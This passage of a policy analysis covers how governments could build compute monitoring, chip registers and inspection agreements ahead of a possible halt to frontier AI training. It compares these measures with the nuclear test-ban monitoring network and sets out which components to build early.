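Privacy protections limit what inspectors learn but not how a government uses that information. Officials who could see every large training run would know which company was ahead, and could use this to help a favoured company or pressure a critic. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic before the Commerce Department used export law against the company's models.

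The danger is greater if the monitoring system can also stop chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would need a valid operating licence to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a company by not renewing them. Adam Thierer expects officials to misuse a mandated kill switch, and in Reason he also raised free-speech concerns. A 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly because opponents feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

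Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development. They argue that limited oversight now could prevent the need for far more invasive measures to control a dangerous AI system after its release. This argument will mainly persuade people who already expect such a system.

A legislature could reduce the danger by separating the power to monitor compute from the power to order a shutdown. One agency could keep the register without being able to issue orders, and a shutdown could require a court's approval. That would protect companies from a vindictive official, though perhaps not from a president who controlled the agency and ignored the court.

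### Do opponents fear the monitoring or a halt?

Some objections to monitoring would remain even if Congress could guarantee that nobody would ever use it to stop AI development. The trade groups that complained about quarterly reports would still object to the paperwork, and i2Coalition would still worry about its members' customers. Omaar's (2024) concern in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, that thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects, would also remain. But Thierer's objection would mostly disappear, because it concerns the power to shut systems down. Nvidia would still have compliance costs and nervous foreign customers, but its warnings about kill switches would be much weaker.

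Opponents have good reason not to believe such a guarantee. Foster originally planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act requires only the tracking, but the version O'Grady criticised would also have required officials to study ways to check a chip's workload or disable smuggled chips. Foster now says he will propose a requirement next year that advanced processors verify a licence before they connect. He wants to stop smuggling, but a government could use the same feature to enforce a halt.

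Even so, tracking exported chips has support that a pause does not. The Senate put the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wants to keep the chip provisions in the final version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, makes a conservative case for location checks. The defence bill was still pending on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass at up to 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

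Most of the support for location checks comes from people who want to keep American chips away from China, and many of them would probably oppose a pause that gave up the American lead. They might also see little reason to track chips inside the United States. So the politics of location checks differ from those of a pause only for exported chips.

### Which levels resemble a pause?

Registering clusters and checking locations are cheap, and neither interferes with training. Identifying customers is also cheap if the rule covers only very large rentals. An AI company that strongly opposes these measures is probably worried about what governments would do next.

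Workload inspection is inexpensive, but it has other drawbacks. In the example above, re-running 1 per cent of the work would cost about $1.5 million a month. Leaving the same 100,000 chips idle would waste about $146 million of computing power a month, though during a selective halt the owner could still use many of them to serve customers.

For a leading developer, however, losing its secrets could be worse than pausing. If every company paused, the leader would still be ahead afterward, but if an inspector leaked its best training method, rivals could catch up within months. A military laboratory would have similar reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. Until the privacy-preserving methods can withstand attack by a state, these objections will be about as strong in ordinary times as during a pause.

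## Which parts can wait, and which must exist first?

A government that wants an off switch should start recording chips, tracking new production and developing monitoring tools long before it expects to halt anything. The inspection agreement and the penalties can wait until it has decided on a halt, though it should draft both earlier. Limits on research are hard to time, because they become less useful with every month of delay, but adopting them early is already a partial pause.

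### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether a component can wait:

- Does it take longer to build than the warning is likely to last?
- Does waiting destroy the chance to build it, or only postpone it?
- What does it cost while nobody is using it?
- Does having it already restrain AI development?

Governments have reason to start early on components that take a long time to build and on those that may be impossible to complete later, but delay affects the two differently. If work on monitoring hardware starts two years late, the hardware arrives two years late, and governments can use a cruder halt in the meantime. But if they wait two years to start recording chip resales, nobody may ever be able to reconstruct the missing records. Governments have reason to wait on components that are expensive to maintain while unused or that slow AI development just by existing.

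Nobody knows how long the warning will be, so this section assumes one year when sorting the parts. Even a much longer warning would not bring back anything that had already disappeared.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach to AI or longer inference makes training limits useless; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases models that can run and spread without human help |
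| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes for the worse |
| Reversible | Owners subvert the monitoring hardware; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; deterrence and enforcement are weak |

These ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Barnett, who neither defines them precisely nor says how long a reversal would take. The general pattern is believable, though, because nobody can make people forget an algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone, while officials can search for missing chips, at great expense, and governments can reverse their decisions.

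Chip tracking is the natural place to begin, because a government can avoid losing track of chips without stopping any training runs. The table seems to imply that governments should deal with algorithms and dangerous models first, but preventing those losses requires somebody to stop doing the research or the training. A government that isn't ready to restrain anyone can only prepare to act before those losses happen.

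Barnett also marks which failures can cause others. Eight of the other 14 failures, including a refusal of international verification, can lead directly to the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. If two governments refused inspections for three years and a company trained such a model in the second year, agreeing to inspections afterward would be too late. Weak enforcement can also do lasting harm by letting research restrictions fail.

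Reversing a political failure can also be slow. The first START treaty took effect 12 years after talks began. But Barnett's rating would be the same whether a reversal took a month or a decade.

Losing track of chips may be less permanent than his rating suggests. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, governments have to find the hidden ones only once. Controlling new production therefore limits how long a poor register does damage, because it keeps owners from replacing hidden chips as they wear out. Better algorithms would, however, make those chips more useful while they lasted.

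### Sorting the components

The table applies the four tests to eight components. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and the first column of answers assumes a year's warning.

| Component | Longer to build than the warning? | Does waiting destroy the chance? | Cost while idle | Already restrains development? | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Only for small clusters | Partly, as resale records disappear | Low | No | Now |
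| Control of new production | Probably not | Yes, if chip-making spreads | Low for tracking, higher for limits on sales | Tracking does not; limits on sales do slightly | Now |
| Monitoring tools | Yes | No, but delay means a cruder halt | Low during research, higher once installed | No | Research now, installation later |
| Legal authority | Not necessarily, but a rushed law would be vague | No | Almost nothing | No | Early, because it is cheap |
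| Capability reporting | No, about three months | Yes, for any warning that officials miss | Low | Hardly | Now |
| Inspection agreement | Possibly | No, unless relations collapse | High if inspections begin, low for a draft | No | Draft and rehearse now, sign with the halt |
| Penalties | No | No | Almost nothing | No | With the inspection agreement |
| Research limits | Not to write, but probably to verify | Yes, since discoveries are permanent | High | Yes | With the halt |

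Although capability reporting is quick to set up, it is worth setting up early because it can give governments more warning. If reports reveal a dangerous trend six months earlier than an accident would have, governments gain six months to put every other component in place.

Governments could wait until late to introduce a crude form of production control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory where inspectors could not track the chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because there are so few factories. If governments wait, however, the number of factories could grow. Barnett therefore wants them to allow exports of chip-making equipment only to countries likely to accept monitoring later. He also notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so control is unlikely to become impractical within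 a year or two. China's growing chip industry is the main reason to hurry.

Monitoring tools would take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip features that could withstand a capable state that feared being caught, though less secure versions might take months. In late 2025 they saw no significant progress since the estimate appeared in 2024, so they thought the work would still take the full two to five years. They say fitting the features to existing chips could take another one or two years, assuming governments were already tracking those chips. A register would therefore shorten the wait for monitoring as well.

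Recent research has made some progress with devices outside the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter can detect training hidden in a declared inference workload, provided the training is synchronous, meaning the chips work in step. A cheat might respond by keeping the chips less closely in step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a similar check using the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. But a meter that works in an experiment is still far from one that a hostile state can't fool. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the tools will decide whether governments have "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they need them.

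A legislature could write a good law within a year, but it has little reason to wait, because an unused law has little downside. Some details would also be easier to settle calmly in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, to move small clusters into monitored data centres. The Constitution would require the government to pay the owners, and a law passed beforehand could set the amount.

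The inspection agreement is the hardest entry to judge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can lead states, even rivals, to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. By August 1963, ten months after the missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Fear can produce an agreement within a year, but the agreement may cover only what states already know how to verify. This is another reason to develop the verification tools first, even if the agreement is signed later.

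Research limits have no good date, so people who want a switch but no pause have to accept that theirs will weaken over time.

### Three packages

A government could build only part of the machinery, and the smallest useful package is probably a domestic order backed by a chip register. An American version could stop frontier training in American data centres, including training by foreign companies that rent chips there. The largest sites could stop within days. If China carried on, the halt would gain about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and perhaps less now. The register would show where the chips were but not what they were running, so officials would have to trust the companies, send inspectors, or cut the power.

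Adding tested verification tools would let customers keep using existing models during a halt. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025 provide about $20 billion worth of computing a month, and a selective halt could keep most of that available. The tools would not prolong a halt by the United States alone, because a Chinese developer would catch up just as fast. They would help persuade China to join, but only if Chinese engineers had also tried to break them, because tests by Americans alone would not reassure China.

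The full agreement adds foreign inspections, penalties and research limits. It could stop frontier training in every member country and support a search for hidden clusters, so the halt might last for years or decades. The halt would start no faster than one ordered domestically. Scher and colleagues would also require 12 months' notice before a country leaves, which would give the others time to respond if that country obeyed. Only this package could deliver the long worldwide halt MIRI wants, and it contains most of what opponents of a pause object to.

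The packages can also be adopted as steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with chip tracking, research on verification and a joint US–China declaration. The two countries would then tell each other confidentially where their data centres were and give notice of large training runs. They would try out verification methods before putting the full agreement into effect. A country could stop after any of these steps and still have learned something about the other's chips.

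### One halt, with and without preparation

Suppose tests show that an American company is close to automating AI research. The president decides to stop frontier training and asks China to do the same. China is alarmed too, but has prepared nothing.

In the prepared case, the United States already has a law covering training and a register of every American cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents. In the unprepared case, it has neither. Both cases assume that US–China talks take five months once American officials can show China reliable figures. Other durations and events without a published source are marked "assumed".

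| When | Order and register in place | Nothing in place |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Officials order every listed site to stop frontier training | The Commerce Department writes to the leading developers, and most stop (assumed) |
| Month 1 | Inspectors compare the chips at the largest sites with the register (assumed) | The biggest cloud companies supply lists of their chips (assumed) |
| Month 3 | Talks are under way, and each country has let the other visit a few sites (assumed) | The first compulsory reports arrive, if officials allow the same 90 days as in 2023; serious talks begin |
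| Month 4 | A developer sues, but the law clearly covers training and the order stands (assumed) | A judge suspends the order for one developer (assumed) |
| Month 5 | Both countries switch off their largest clusters | Congress debates an emergency law (assumed) |
| Month 6 | The halt covers both countries | The nearest Chinese company catches up, by Scher and colleagues' estimate |
| Month 8 | Inspectors are looking for small clusters | Both countries switch off their largest clusters, if the United States has held out this long |
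| Month 24 | Officials reach the last clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, if the draft treaty's schedule holds | Officials are still finding clusters of several hundred chips (assumed) |

A register makes little difference on the first day, because officials know where to find the leading developers without one. It matters over the next few months because it saves about three months of collecting figures. With a register, a joint halt can begin as soon as talks end, while without one it begins about three months later. If a Chinese company would catch up after six months, the register determines whether the halt comes in time only when talks take between three and six months. If talks are shorter, the halt comes in time even without a register, and if they are longer, it comes too late even with one, unless China agrees to stop temporarily while they continue.

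Preparing for the talks could therefore matter as much as preparing the register. If the two governments had already agreed on a draft and practised inspections at a few civilian sites, the talks might take two months instead of five, which would leave enough time even if the figures were late.

The last row is optimistic because even the two-year schedule assumes preparation that this case doesn't include. One article of the draft treaty sets a faster schedule, giving each country only 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

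In both cases the two countries would also have to keep many chips switched off, or rely on bandwidth limits that a clever developer might evade. Robust monitoring would probably not be ready by month 24 if work on it began only on day 1. Companies and customers would put growing pressure on each government to end the halt, and a register would do little to relieve that pressure.

### A monitoring network without a treaty

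The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a good test of this sorting because its members built the monitoring but never brought the ban into force. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, would outlaw all nuclear explosions. According to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty, 188 countries have signed and 179 have ratified. The treaty can't take effect until all 44 named countries with nuclear technology ratify it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

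The network exists anyway. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the treaty requires its verification system to work from the day it takes effect, so staff began preparing in March 1997. They planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations had passed certification by the end of 2025. The stations detect shock waves in the ground and sound waves in the oceans and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. The network detected every nuclear test that North Korea declared, and members receive the time, place and size of a suspected explosion within hours. The organisation's budget is about $130 million a year, less than a fifth of the $700 million computing cost of the training run described earlier.

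The treaty's members ended up with roughly the division that follows from the four tests. The sensors came first because they took decades to build, cost little and stopped nobody from testing a bomb. On-site inspections are more intrusive and have to wait for the treaty to take effect. The system also includes a procedure for asking another country to explain a suspicious event and measures to build confidence (CTBTO, 2025). The members have kept the monitoring going for almost 30 years without a ban in force, though they didn't set out to do so.

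Some countries that have not accepted the ban still help to monitor it. China hosts several stations, one of which passed certification in 2025, and the United States hosts others. This is the best historical evidence that governments may tolerate the means to monitor an activity without agreeing to prohibit it. The network also has other uses, such as tsunami warnings, which give countries a reason to support it even if they don't expect a treaty. A chip register could similarly help with export controls.

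But monitoring nuclear tests is much less intrusive than monitoring AI. An explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so a seismometer in Norway can detect a test in North Korea without North Korea's permission. A training run produces no such signal, so somebody has to count the chips, read a meter inside the data centre or see what the machines are doing. China's willingness to host a station that listens for distant explosions is very weak evidence that it would let Americans into its data centres. Companies also make money from training AI models, but not from nuclear tests.

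The network can detect nuclear tests but not stop them, so it can't show whether a government would obey an order to stop. The CTBTO counts ten occasions since 1996 on which countries have tested nuclear weapons, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and credits the treaty with creating a strong norm against testing. Some of the fall probably has causes other than the monitoring, including the end of the Cold War.

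An AI register without an inspection agreement would leave governments with no way to send inspectors if one of them accused another of secret training. Nuclear test monitors face a similar problem. At the end of 2025, Trump accused China and Russia of conducting nuclear tests and said he wanted the United States to respond with its own, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. Both countries say they have kept to the moratorium on testing. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, the nuclear test-ban organization, replied by pointing to what its network could detect, but he couldn't send inspectors to look.

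Unused capacity also decays. The CTBTO warns that some of its equipment is getting too old to keep running, yet its members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation. It planned a full rehearsal of an on-site inspection in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014. Inspectors of AI would need to practice much more often, because the chips and training methods they had learned about would be out of date within a few years.

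The test ban also shows how long the politically difficult part can remain unfinished. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that countries at a 2025 conference praised the monitoring network but worried that the treaty might never take effect. The network has still been useful because its sensors work from a distance. An AI halt between rivals could not last nearly as long without inspections, so leaving the agreement on inspections until the end is much riskier.
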